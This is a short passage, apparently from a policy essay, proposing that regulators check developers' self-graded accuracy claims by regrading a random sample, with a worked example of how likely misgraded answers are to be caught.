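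For accuracy claims, the developer could grade the answers and the regulator could regrade a random sample of them. Suppose a developer grades 900 answers and marks 45 wrong ones as correct, which lowers its reported error rate by five percentage points. If the regulator regrades 100 of the 900, it will find five of them on average, and the chance that it finds none is below 1%. The regrading would take a little over three hours, so even an understaffed regulator could do it for every developer whose correction it accepts.
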